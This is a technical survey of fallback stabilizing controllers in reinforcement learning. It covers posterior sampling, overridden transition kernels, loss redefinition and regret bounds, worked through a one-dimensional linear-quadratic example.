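# Fallback stabilizing controllers in reinforcement learning: what overriding the learner does to regret and to safety

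## Why does a learning controller need a fallback?

A learning controller runs a system it does not fully know, such as a robot, a web server or a network of queues, and uses the data it collects to improve. Engineers often pair it with a fallback controller, a fixed controller designed in advance that takes over when the system strays too far and hands control back once the system returns. The fallback does not learn, because its designers chose it to work on every system they might plausibly face. For the same reason, it is usually not especially well suited to any of them.

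Control theory and reinforcement learning share a few basic terms. The state x_t is the list of numbers that describes the system at step t, such as positions and speeds for a robot or queue lengths for a network. The action u_t (many authors write a_t) is what the controller does at that step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from the current state alone or from the whole history. After each action, the system moves to a new state, partly at random. The transition kernel p(dy | x, a, Θ) gives the distribution of the next state y for a state x, an action a and the system's parameters Θ. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, call the states, actions, kernel and rewards together a Markov decision process. Control theorists usually count costs instead of rewards, which changes only the sign.

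Each step has a cost c(x_t, u_t). For a system that runs on without end, the natural score for a policy π is its long-run average cost,

J(π; Θ) = lim sup (1/T) · E[c(x_1, u_1) + … + c(x_T, u_T)] as T → ∞,

and J(Θ) stands for the lowest value that any policy can reach on the system with parameters Θ.

A learner that does not know Θ will have a higher cost than this. Its regret over T steps is its total cost minus that of a stated comparator. If regret grows more slowly than T, for example as √T, the learner's average cost per step approaches the comparator's. Bayes regret averages this quantity over the noise, the algorithm's random choices, and systems drawn from a prior. Gagrani, Sudhakara and colleagues (2021), in *A modified Thompson sampling-based learning algorithm for unknown linear systems*, write it as E[Σ c(x_t, u_t) − T·J(θ)], so their comparator is computed from the true system.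 Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari (2014), in *Bayesian Optimal Control of Smoothly Parameterized Systems*, chose a weaker comparator, the best policy given only the prior. They had in mind mass-produced devices, whose manufacturer cares more about average performance across the batch than about the worst unit. The other common kind of guarantee bounds the regret on one fixed system with high probability. Gagrani and colleagues note that neither kind of bound implies the other when costs have no upper limit.

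Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) is a simple way to act under this uncertainty. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible systems, starting with the prior and updating it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. From time to time it draws one system at random from the current distribution, computes the optimal policy for that system, and follows it until the next draw. The learner explores because the draws, and therefore the policies, vary while the uncertainty is wide. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, and Strens brought it to reinforcement learning in 2000. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved that PSRL's Bayes regret grows roughly like √T when there are finitely many states and actions and the task restarts at fixed intervals. Their proof relies on the fact that the drawn system and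 the true system have the same distribution given the history so far, so the optimal value computed for the draw equals the true system's optimal value on average. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the unmodified algorithm reaches the best possible rate in such finite problems, up to logarithmic factors and for any prior.

### When the state can grow without limit

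In those finite problems, a bad draw can do only limited harm. Goo and Hong's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an episode of H steps loses at most H, and the next episode starts afresh. But if a system never restarts and its state has no upper limit, a policy that is optimal for the wrong model can make the state grow at every step. The cost rises as the state grows, and the next policy has to start from wherever the last one left off.

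Keeping the other two protections can make the problem less severe. Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, let the state be any point in space but keep the rewards bounded and restart the system after every H steps. They then prove that, with high probability, the visited states stay inside a ball whose radius grows only logarithmically with time.

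Learning is harder without restarts. Adler and Subramanian (2023), in *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, study queues of unlimited length with unbounded costs, and point out that after an unstable policy, the expected time to leave a bad set of states can be infinite. They assume that every policy the learner might pick keeps every system in the family stable. A learner that tries to minimize cost may not find a stable policy either. Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, trained deep reinforcement learning algorithms to minimize the distance to a desired state, such as empty queues, and often got policies that drifted far from it.

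### A one-dimensional example

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard setting in which one can work all this out by hand. The next state is linear in the state and the action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. In one dimension, with the simplest coefficients,

x_{t+1} = θx_t + u_t + w_t, with cost x_t² + u_t² at each step,

where the w_t are independent standard normal draws. The learner knows only that θ lies in [0.5, 1.5]. With no control at all, the state stays moderate if θ is below 1 and grows exponentially if θ is above 1.

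Suppose first that the controller does know θ. The best policy then satisfies the Bellman equation for average cost,

J + h(x) = min over u of { x² + u² + E[h(θx + u + w)] },

in which h(x) measures the extra total cost that a start at x brings. Try h(x) = Px². The noise has variance 1, so the expectation equals P(θx + u)² + P, and matching the constants gives J = P. Setting the derivative in u to zero gives u + P(θx + u) = 0, hence

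u = −Kx, with K = θP/(1 + P).

Substituting this back leaves P = 1 + θ²P/(1 + P). Multiplying through by 1 + P gives the Riccati equation in one dimension,

P² − θ²P − 1 = 0, with positive root P = (θ² + √(θ⁴ + 4))/2.

Under this policy the state obeys x_{t+1} = (θ − K)x_t + w_t, so the system is stable when the absolute value of θ − K is below 1. The last column below shows the result of applying each gain to a system whose true θ is 1.5.

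| θ in the learner's model | P (best average cost) | Gain K | Multiplier if the model is right | Multiplier if the true θ is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| 1.0 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 2.63 | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

A learner that has drawn θ = 0.5 uses a gain of about 0.27, which suits the system in its model. If the true θ is 1.5, however, the state grows by about 23% a step. Starting from zero, noise alone takes it to a typical size of 93 after 20 steps and about 52,000 after 50. Any draw below about 0.85 would destabilize this system. Under a uniform prior on the range, about 4% of first draws produce a gain that is unstable for the true θ.

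Runs like this can be very rare and still account for most of the average cost. With the gain of 0.27, the expected cost of a single step after 50 steps is about 2.9 billion. If a learner had a one-in-a-million chance of keeping that gain for 50 steps, that chance alone would add about 2,900 to its expected cost at that step, compared with an expected cost of 2.63 per step under the best controller for θ = 1.5.

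Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Unknown Linear Dynamics with Almost Optimal Regret*, analyse a continuous-time version of the same system in which the unknown coefficient a may be any real number. They first consider a natural strategy, which is to observe the system briefly, estimate a, and then use the policy that is optimal for that estimate. For a large positive a and a start at q_0, the probability of a badly wrong estimate shrinks like exp(−c·q_0²·a), while the cost of acting on it for a time T grows like q_0²·exp(C·T·a). Both exponents contain a, so whether the small probability offsets the large cost depends on how q_0² compares with T. The expected cost of a bad estimate is negligible when the system starts far from zero, but the strategy fails when it starts near zero. They therefore use this strategy only until |q| first reaches a threshold, and then switch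 to one designed for large states, where the signal is much stronger than the noise. The second strategy estimates a again, so it is not a fixed fallback, but a threshold triggers the switch in the same way.

A fair objection is that a runaway state is also very informative. In the example, the learner's error in θ is roughly 1/√(x_1² + … + x_t²), so a single state of size 20 is enough to bring it down to about 0.05, and a learner that redraws promptly will usually drop the bad gain long before step 50. The theorem of Gagrani and colleagues requires the controller that is optimal for any φ in the allowed set to stabilize every other θ in the set, and the pair θ = 1.5, φ = 0.5 breaks this condition. Yet in the 2022 conference talk on the paper, Gagrani and colleagues (2022) reported simulations in which regret still grew like √T when the condition failed, which seems to support the objection.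 They suspected that an earlier, stricter form of the condition was a limitation of the proof and not of the algorithm.

So a fallback is needed partly for the proofs, but not only for them. The same talk warns that stability with high probability is not enough in the Bayesian setting, and the arithmetic above shows why, since the average includes the runs that the high-probability statement leaves out. Lu and Mo (2023), in *Almost Surely √T Regret Bound for Adaptive LQR*, make a similar point about gains computed from least-squares estimates. Because the noise is Gaussian, such a gain may be destabilizing however much data the learner has collected. A physical plant also may not survive even the twenty steps that a quick learner needs to notice its mistake. Whether it does depends on the plant and can't be established by a regret bound.

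### The fallback, in the example and in practice

In the example, a simple fallback is u = −x. The state then follows x_{t+1} = (θ − 1)x_t + w_t, and since θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the multiplier lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Each step therefore at least halves the state before new noise is added. From a state of 100, five steps reduce the initial state's contribution to about 3 or less, and the long-run variance never exceeds 4/3. The fallback achieves this without knowledge of θ, but it applies a strong correction even when the system doesn't need one. If it were used at every step with θ = 0.5, the cost would be 2.67 per step, compared with 1.13 for the best controller.

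The example is an easy case. A gain k stabilizes every θ in an interval only if it is less than 1 from both ends, so no such gain exists for an interval of width 2 or more. Having a fallback therefore requires prior knowledge about the system. According to *Controller Identifiability* (2026), knowing a stabilizing controller and the input matrix (here the coefficient 1 on u_t) makes expected regret as low as order log T attainable. Some learners can do without a known fallback. *Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (2026) studies linear systems with noisy measurements and gives regret guarantees over a whole family of models, without prior knowledge of one controller that stabilizes them all. The learner has to select stabilizing controllers as it goes, and selecting them and handling wrong selections adds at most a logarithmic expected cost.

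Engineers used fallback controllers well before regret theorists studied them. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari model a practice from applications such as robotics, where a stabilizing controller switches on automatically and stays on as long as the state is "large". This controller uses a lot of energy because it must be robust enough to drive every possible system back to the safe region, so a good learner should avoid relying on it. *RL-QN* (2020) takes a similar approach to queueing networks, using a learned policy while the state is below a threshold and a simple baseline policy above it.

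Safety engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without guarantees, a high-assurance controller that stabilizes the system but may perform less well, and a decision module that switches between them. The module can base its decision on the proposed action as well as the current state, so it can intervene before the system reaches a dangerous state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a single predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

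The learner's freedom depends on how large a set of states the fallback can recover the system from. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) treat this as the central limitation of the Simplex approach. The engineer must certify a region of attraction, the set of states from which the safe controller is guaranteed to bring the system back, and a cautious estimate of that region makes the fallback take over early. In the example, the region of attraction for u = −x is the whole line, so the designer can choose the width of the safe region based on the costs. Outside the safe region, the learner's choice of action has no effect, so the learner in effect faces a system with a different transition kernel.

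## How is the override written as a modified transition kernel?

Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari built this idea into an algorithm called Stabilized Lazy PSRL. It wraps a simple check around Lazy PSRL, a version of posterior sampling that keeps its drawn model until it has learned substantially more. The designer supplies a prior, a safe region R and a fallback π_stab. At each step t, the algorithm then does the following:

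1. Check whether the state x_t lies in R.
2. If it does, take the action a_t from Lazy PSRL.
3. If it does not, set a_t = π_stab(x_t).
4. Execute a_t and observe the next state x_{t+1}.
5. Pass a_t and x_{t+1} to Lazy PSRL.

The check in line 1 uses only the current state, so the fallback starts as soon as the state leaves R and stops as soon as it returns.

In line 2, Lazy PSRL computes a near-optimal action for the model it drew last. It measures what it has learned with a matrix V_t, which starts at a fixed V and grows by M(x_t, a_t) at each step. It draws a new model when the determinant of V_t has doubled since the last draw. (In the version Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari published in 2015, the user chooses the factor.) In the running example, only θ is unknown and M(x, a) is x². With R = [−2, 2], every step outside R therefore adds more than 4 to V_t, so a long excursion soon leads to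 a new draw.

Line 5 passes on the action that the system received. Suppose the true θ is 1.5, the state is 3, and the learner has drawn θ = 0.5. The learner would have chosen an action of about −0.80, but the fallback executes −3, and without noise the next state is 1.5. From the executed action the learner infers θ = (1.5 + 3)/3 = 1.5, which is correct. From its own proposal it would infer (1.5 + 0.80)/3 = 0.77, and the best gain for that value would still destabilize the system. In a marginal note in the 2014 draft, Szepesvari asked whether a stabilizing controller is a problem for the Gaussian posterior formula. It isn't if the update uses executed actions, because the fallback is a known rule, so its choice of action carries no extra information about Θ and cancels in Bayes' rule.

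### The overridden kernel

One can also move the fallback out of the algorithm and into the system. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari define the overridden kernel as

p′(dy | x, a, Θ) = p(dy | x, a, Θ) if x is in R,

p′(dy | x, a, Θ) = p(dy | x, π_stab(x), Θ) if x is outside R.

In the example, with the fallback u = −x, the next state under p′ has a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean

θx + a if |x| ≤ 2, and (θ − 1)x if |x| > 2.

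The action a does not appear in the second case. From a state of 3 with θ = 1.5, the next state has mean 1.5 whatever the learner proposes, and it lies in R with probability 69%.

The change matters most for bad policies. With θ = 1.5, a learner that keeps the gain of 0.27 destabilizes the original system. In the overridden system, the mean next state under the same gain is at most 2.47 when the current state is inside R, and the fallback halves the state when it is outside R. If the state starts at zero, its expected square therefore never exceeds about 9.5.

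### Why the two descriptions match

Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari use p′ to avoid separately analyzing an algorithm with two controllers. They argue that Stabilized Lazy PSRL in p has the same expected total cost as plain Lazy PSRL in p′. A regret theorem for the plain algorithm then also covers the stabilized one if p′ satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

They give this argument in one sentence, but it is easy to check by following two runs with the same true Θ, noise and random draws. Suppose both have reached the same state x with the same posterior and V_t.

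If x is in R, both runs execute the same action and reach the same next state. If x is outside R, the stabilized run executes π_stab(x) in p, while the plain run takes some action a in p′, where the choice of a does not affect the transition. The next states are again the same. The posteriors also agree, because the stabilized run's likelihood p(y | x, π_stab(x), Θ) is by definition p′(y | x, a, Θ). By induction, the two runs visit the same states at every step.

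This requires both learners to choose the same action inside R, so the learner within Stabilized Lazy PSRL has to plan for p′. This requirement is only implicit in the pseudocode, and it complicates the example. The gain K from the Riccati equation is optimal if the learner keeps control everywhere. In the overridden system, the fallback's gain of 1 replaces K beyond ±2, so the best action inside R is generally different and no longer has a simple formula. A learner that uses K anyway makes a small planning error at typical steps. The regret bound includes the sum of these errors, which grows in proportion to T.

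Even when the learner is told which action was executed, it may plan for the system with or without the override, depending on its learning objective. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* for finite systems with discounted rewards, using a more general model in which the executed action can depend in any way on the state and the policy. Methods that solve the Bellman optimality equation, such as Q-learning, arrive at the best policy for the system without the override. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward look for the best policy with the override in place.

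### The smoothness assumption carries over

The theorem for plain Lazy PSRL assumes that the next state changes smoothly with the parameters. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari write the next state as

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, Θ, z_{t+1}),

where z_{t+1} is a uniform random number between 0 and 1 that supplies the noise. For any two allowed parameters Θ and Θ̃ and the same z, they require

E‖f(x, a, Θ, z) − f(x, a, Θ̃, z)‖ ≤ ‖Θ − Θ̃‖_{M(x, a)}.

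Here ‖D‖²_M is the spectral norm (the largest singular value) of DᵀMD, and M is the map that the algorithm sums in V_t. M determines how far an error in the parameters can shift the predicted next state.

For the overridden system, they replace both maps outside R:

- f′(x, a, Θ, z) = f(x, a, Θ, z) in R, and f(x, π_stab(x), Θ, z) outside it.
- M′(x, a) = M(x, a) in R, and M(x, π_stab(x)) outside it.

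The proof has two cases. Inside R, the override changes nothing, so the original inequality still holds. Outside R, the original inequality holds for every action, including π_stab(x), which gives the inequality for f′ and M′. The learner can still compute M′ because it knows the fallback. The theorem also requires the fallback to be deterministic and to depend only on the current state, so that π_stab(x) is a single action.

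In the example, M′ and M are both x², because the coefficient on the action is known. They differ if this coefficient, b, is also unknown. The parameter is then the pair (θ, b), and M(x, a) is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (x², xa) and (xa, a²). Outside R the action is −x, so M′ has rows (x², −x²) and (−x², x²). If the learner overestimates θ and b by the same amount, the errors cancel in M′, and the learner's predictions outside R are still correct. While the fallback is on, the learner can therefore estimate only the difference θ − b, and it needs data from inside R to estimate θ and b separately.

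The theorem also assumes that the value function, h in the Bellman equation, is bounded and does not change too steeply. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari assume this directly for p′. It would not follow from the same property of p, because p′ can change abruptly at the edge of R. For example, with θ = 1.5 and a gain of 0.27, the mean next state is 2.47 from x = 2 but only about 1 from a point just outside R.

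### The loss has to change too

The matching runs visit the same states, but they must also incur the same loss. In both versions of the paper, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari measure regret against the best controller of p′ with the original loss ℓ(x, a). The argument here against this choice is an inference from their definitions and does not come from the paper.

Outside R, the stabilized algorithm incurs the loss of the action it executes, ℓ(x, π_stab(x)). A controller in p′ with the loss ℓ incurs the loss of the action it selects, even though that action has no effect on the next state. It can therefore select the action with the lowest loss while the fallback stabilizes the system. At x = 3 in the example, the executed action gives a loss of 3² + (−3)² = 18, but a comparator that selects 0 incurs a loss of only 9 and reaches the same next state.

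To make the costs match, one has to overwrite the loss in the same way as the kernel:

ℓ′(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) if x is in R, and ℓ(x, π_stab(x)) if x is outside R.

The gap between the two losses is large enough that no learner could achieve √T regret under ℓ in this example. A comparator evaluated under ℓ can copy any learner inside R and propose the action 0 outside it. It then visits the same states as the learner, and its loss is x² lower at each step outside R. Because of the noise, this reduction averages at least 0.26 per step, whatever the learner does and whatever θ is. The minimum occurs when the next state has mean zero. Regret against the best such comparator therefore grows by at least about 0.26 per step, or 2,600 over 10,000 steps, when √T is 100.

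The choice of loss also affects whether a remark in the published version holds. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari point out that if the optimal controller for p never triggers the fallback, it is also optimal for p′. This is true with ℓ′ because every policy in p′ then has the same loss as a policy in p that plays π_stab outside R, so none can have a lower loss than the optimal controller for p.

With ℓ it can fail. Take θ = 1, keep R = [−2, 2], and replace the Gaussian noise with a fair coin flip that adds or subtracts 1.2. Starting from zero, the best controller of the original system keeps the state within ±1.95 and never triggers the fallback. Now compare a policy that always names 0. The state moves between 0, ±1.2 and ±2.4, and the fallback brings it back whenever it reaches ±2.4. It spends half its time at ±1.2 and a quarter at ±2.4, which gives these average costs:

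| Policy | Cost per step with ℓ | Cost per step with ℓ′ |
|---|---|---|
| Best controller of the original system | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Always name 0 | 2.16 | 3.60 |

Under the loss ℓ, doing nothing looks better than optimal control, so a learner that planned with ℓ would come to rely on the expensive fallback.

Related work mostly bases the reward or cost on the executed action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study safeguards that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. When they treat the safeguard as part of the environment, they apply it to both the transitions and the rewards. They note that this leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and so preserves its existing guarantees, which is also the reasoning behind p′. Langlois and Everitt also base the reward on the executed action. By contrast, *Adaptive Shielding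 via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) defines the reward using the control action the agent chose. If the reward depends on that action, this convention creates the same gap as ℓ whenever a safeguard replaces it. The gap does not arise in *RL-QN* because the cost there is the total queue length, which doesn't depend on the action, so ℓ′ equals ℓ and changing the kernel is enough.

With ℓ′, all actions chosen outside R have the same consequences and cost. Markgraf and colleagues call it action aliasing when several proposed actions lead to the same executed one. Action aliasing can hinder learners that improve their policy by following the gradient of an estimated value function, because the gradient vanishes. Lazy PSRL avoids this problem outside R because the system never executes the actions Lazy PSRL would choose there.

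### Fallbacks with a timer

Some fallbacks stay on for a while after the state has returned. *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller* (Lu and Mo, 2022) applies a learned gain K_1 until the size of (K_1 − K_0)x reaches a threshold, then applies the fallback gain K_0 for a fixed number of steps. The trigger itself depends only on the current state and the learner's proposed action, because (K_1 − K_0)x is the difference between that action and the fallback's. The modified kernel p′ can therefore represent the trigger with a set of permitted state-action pairs in place of R.

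The timer is harder to accommodate because it means the overridden system is no longer a Markov decision process in x alone. Suppose that the fallback in the example stays on for at least three steps, and let θ = 1.5 and the learner's gain be 0.27. When the state is 1, the next state has mean 0.5 if the timer is still running and 1.23 if it has run out. The state and the proposed action are the same in both cases, but the distribution of the next state depends on what happened earlier.

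Adding the timer to the state solves this. Lu and Mo keep a counter ξ of the fallback steps that remain, and their switching rule takes the current ξ as an input and returns the next one. For a dwell time of d steps and a safe region R, the rule becomes:

| Current situation | Executed action | Next counter |
|---|---|---|
| ξ = 0 and x in R | The learner's a | 0 |
| ξ = 0 and x outside R | π_stab(x) | d − 1 |
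| ξ > 0 | π_stab(x) | ξ − 1 |

The pair (x, ξ) is Markov, and setting d = 1 recovers the original p′. The smoothness assumption also still holds, because the next counter depends on the current pair and not on Θ, so it is the same for any two parameter values, and M′ is again M at the executed action. As before, the new loss is computed from the executed action.

Hysteresis, where the fallback switches on and off at different thresholds, needs a similar addition. If the fallback switches on when |x| exceeds 2 and off only when |x| falls to 1 or below, either controller could be active at x = 1.5. One extra bit recording whether the fallback acted at the previous step is enough to determine which.

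The learner also has to plan with the counter or bit. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) pairs the system's state with the state of a safeguard automaton, a small machine that tracks progress through a safety rule. The best policy for the pair needs no memory, but it needs a finite amount when expressed as a policy for the original system. Controllers can also have internal states, such as estimates of the system's state from noisy measurements. For such controllers, *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems* (2022) proves stability for the combined state of the system and both controllers. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) uses fallback controllers and minimum dwell times in a linear system that switches between several modes, so a Markov description has to include both the current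 mode and the timer.

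## What regret bound has been stated for the overridden system?

Once the override is part of the kernel, Stabilized Lazy PSRL is plain Lazy PSRL running on p′, so a regret bound for the plain algorithm can cover both. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari give one theorem for each. Their Theorem 2 bounds the Bayes regret of plain Lazy PSRL:

R_T = Õ(√T) + Σ_T, where Σ_T = E[σ_1] + … + E[σ_T].

The symbol Õ omits constants and powers of log T. The planner's error at step t, σ_t, is the amount by which the chosen action misses the minimum in the Bellman equation of the model the learner has drawn. Theorem 3 gives Stabilized Lazy PSRL the same bound on p′, except that Σ_T includes σ_t only when the state is in R. Outside R the learner's action has no effect, so a planning error there does not add to the regret.

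Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, found a fault in the published proof of Theorem 2 and recommended treating the result as a conjecture. Theorem 3 depends on Theorem 2.

### The comparator belongs to p′

Theorem 3 measures regret against the Bayes-optimal controller of p′, not of p. This comparator uses the prior and learns optimally from its data, but the fallback also overrides it whenever the state leaves R. The bound therefore excludes any loss the override itself adds. In the running example with θ = 0.5, the learner and the comparator both incur a loss of 18 from the fallback's action at x = 3, while the best controller of the original system would incur about 9.6 there.

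The two versions of Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari's paper define regret differently. The 2014 draft subtracts the total cost of the Bayes-optimal policy, while the published version subtracts T·J(Θ*), where Θ* is the true parameters. The second comparator is harder to match because a controller needs to know Θ* to reach J(Θ*). The proof uses this comparator in both versions. By the Bellman equation, no policy can have an expected total cost below T·E[J(Θ*)] − H, where H is an upper bound on the value function, so switching to the Bayes-optimal policy as the comparator can raise the regret by at most H.

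The planner's errors contribute to the regret only through their sum. An average error of 0.01 per step adds 100 to the regret over T = 10,000 steps, which equals √T. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari remark that one might have expected the errors to compound, because each action affects all later states.

### What the theorems assume

The smoothness condition from the construction of p′ still applies, so an error D in the parameters shifts the next state by at most ‖D‖_{M(x, a)} on average. The other conditions concern the posterior, the value function and the size of M.

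**The posterior must concentrate.** For some constant C, there must be an estimate Θ̂_t at every step, computed from the data so far, with

E‖Θ* − Θ̂_t‖²_{V_t} ≤ C and E‖Θ′_t − Θ̂_t‖²_{V_t} ≤ C,

where Θ′_t is a fresh draw from the posterior. The matrix V_t gives more weight to errors in directions about which the learner has more data. Where V_t grows in proportion to t, the error has to shrink like 1/√t. Only the proof uses Θ̂_t, so the algorithm never has to compute it.

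Suppose the prior in the example is normal with variance 1/V, restricted to [0.5, 1.5]. Without the restriction, the posterior variance would be 1/V_t. The restriction can only reduce it, so C = 1 is enough. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, n state variables and m unknown coefficients per state variable, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari obtain C = 2nm³. This is larger than necessary, since a standard normal vector with m entries has an expected squared length of m, which would give nm.

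Data collected under the fallback cause no difficulty here. When both θ and b are unknown, these data carry no information about equal errors in the two coefficients, but V_t doesn't grow in that direction either. The condition is also weaker than the concentration inequalities in Osband and colleagues' proof, which bound the probability of a large error, not just the mean squared error. *Posterior Sampling for Large Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2017) keeps a condition of this type for a later variant of the algorithm and shows that certain recommendation systems satisfy it.

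**The value function must be bounded and not too steep.** For every Θ in the prior's support, the overridden system must have a solution of the average-cost optimality equation,

J′(Θ) + h′(x, Θ) = min over a of { ℓ′(x, a) + ∫ h′(y, Θ) p′(dy | x, a, Θ) },

with 0 ≤ h′ ≤ H and |h′(x, Θ) − h′(y, Θ)| ≤ B‖x − y‖. This is the Bellman equation from the one-dimensional example, written for p′ and with the loss of the executed action. H limits how much a bad starting state can cost in total, and B limits how quickly that cost changes from one state to the next.

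The running example violates both parts of this condition. Outside R, the fallback's loss is 2x² and h′ is never negative, so the equation gives h′(x) ≥ 2x² − J′, and therefore no finite H can hold for every x.

The limit on steepness fails at the edge of R. With θ = 0.5, the learner is still in control at x = 2, and if it does nothing, the next state has mean 1. Just beyond the edge, the fallback applies an action of about −2, and the next state has mean −1. The system is symmetric around zero, so both cases have the same expected future loss, but the fallback's action adds 4 to the current loss. The value function therefore jumps by at least 4 at the edge, so no finite B can bound its steepness there.

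Some changes to the example would make it regular enough. If the actions lie between −3 and 3 and the noise never exceeds 3 in size, a state that starts in R never leaves [−9, 9], and h′ is bounded. The jump in h′ remains, but the proof uses only the average of h′ over the next state, which changes gradually with the parameters if the noise has a smooth density. A multiple of H then replaces B.

The published abstract lists linear-quadratic regulation among the problems the analysis covers. However, the corollary for linear systems with Gaussian noise restricts the prior to parameters for which the value-function condition holds. If the cost is quadratic in the state and the state is unbounded, no parameters satisfy this condition, with or without the override, so the corollary does not apply to that problem.

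**M must be bounded, or the fallback must be effective.** Theorem 2 requires trace M(x, a) ≤ Φ² for every state and action. In the example M is x², so the state itself would have to be bounded. Theorem 3 replaces this requirement with a condition on the fallback. Start at any x in R, take any allowed action a once, and apply π_stab at every step after that. For every Θ in the prior's support, the resulting states and actions must satisfy

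E[trace M(x_t, a_t)] ≤ Φ² for every t ≥ 1.

The condition limits only an average, so the state may occasionally be very large. In the example, actions lie between −3 and 3, and the worst case is x = 2, a = 3 and θ = 1.5. The next state then has mean 6 and expected square 37. One step of the fallback reduces the expected square to at most 37/4 + 1, or about 10, so Φ² = 37 is enough.

In the example, the condition rules out unbounded actions, because a single one could send the state arbitrarily far before the fallback takes over, and no value of Φ would satisfy the condition. The condition must also hold for every Θ in the prior's support, which rules out an unrestricted normal prior on θ. Such a prior gives some probability to every interval on the line, however far out, and no single fallback works for all those systems.

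### The proof as published

The argument is the same for both kernels, so the primes can go. Let Θ̃_t be the model that the learner is using at step t and h_t its value function. Let x̃_{t+1} be the next state that this model would produce from the same state, action and noise. The learner's action is optimal for Θ̃_t up to σ_t, so the Bellman equation gives

ℓ(x_t, a_t) ≤ J(Θ̃_t) + h_t(x_t) − E[h_t(x̃_{t+1})] + σ_t.

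Regret, however, involves J(Θ*), not J(Θ̃_t). Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari substitute one for the other using an argument that Osband and colleagues made for tasks that restart. In those tasks, the drawn and true models have the same distribution at the time of the draw, though Goo and Hong caution that this does not make the two models equal. Osband and Van Roy dispute the substitution for Lazy PSRL, which has no fixed episodes.

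If one accepts the replacement, the regret is at most Σ_T plus the sum of E[h_t(x_t) − h_t(x̃_{t+1})]. This would be a telescoping sum, in which each term cancels part of the next, if the model never changed and always predicted correctly. The proof therefore adds and subtracts h_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) and h_t(x_{t+1}). The telescoping part leaves at most H, and the result is

R_T ≤ Σ_T + H + Σ_t E[h_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) − h_t(x_{t+1})] + Σ_t E[h_t(x_{t+1}) − h_t(x̃_{t+1})].

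A term in the first of these sums over t can be nonzero only when the learner draws a new model. The second sum measures how far the model's prediction of the next state is from the truth.

**Policy changes.** Each new draw adds at most H, so the proof needs to limit the number of draws. Under the doubling rule, det V_t has grown by a factor of at least 2^K after K draws, but it can't exceed (trace V + Φ²T)^m. With V scaled so that det V is at least 1, this gives

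K ≤ m log₂(trace V + Φ²T).

In the example, m is 1. If V = 1 and x² averages 2 over 10,000 steps, V_t grows from 1 to about 20,000, which allows at most 14 draws. Osband and Van Roy explain that a fixed timetable would not work as well because, if each policy change adds some regret, changing the policy at fixed intervals makes total regret grow in proportion to T. Optimistic algorithms for finite problems already used the same doubling rule, starting a new phase once the number of visits to some state and action had doubled.

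**Model error.** By the two smoothness conditions, the prediction error at step t adds at most B·E‖Θ̃_t − Θ*‖_{M_t}, with M_t = M(x_t, a_t). The proof measures both models from the estimate Θ̂ that was available at the last draw. It then bounds each distance by a product:

‖Θ − Θ̂‖_{M_t} ≤ ‖Θ − Θ̂‖_{V_t} · ‖V_t^{−1/2}‖_{M_t}.

The factor ‖Θ − Θ̂‖_{V_t} measures the parameter error, weighted by the data collected. Its expected square was at most C at the last draw. The determinant of V_t has at most doubled since then, so the expected square is still at most 2C. Without the doubling rule, the learner could keep an old model while V_t grew, and the 2C bound would no longer hold.

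The factor ‖V_t^{−1/2}‖_{M_t} compares the information in the current step with everything the learner has collected before. In the example its square is x_t²/V_t. A state of 2 gives 4 when V_t is 1 and 0.0004 when V_t is 10,000. A step can be very informative only if V_t grows by a large proportion, which can't happen often. The log-determinant lemma makes this precise. If one counts each squared factor as at most 1, their sum over T steps is at most

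2m log((trace V + TΦ²)/m) − 2 log det V.

The square root in the theorem comes from combining the two parts with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The squared parameter errors add up to at most 2CT, and the squared information factors add up to at most a multiple of log T, so the sum of the products is at most a multiple of √(T log T).

With the constants that Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari give, the full bound is

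R_T ≤ Σ_T + H + Hm log₂(trace V + Φ²T) + 4B√(CmT · max(1, Φ²/λ) · log((trace V + TΦ²)/m)),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of V. If a factor G replaces the 2 in the doubling rule, as in the published version, a larger G means fewer policy changes, but the learner keeps each model for longer, and the bound on the model error grows like √G.

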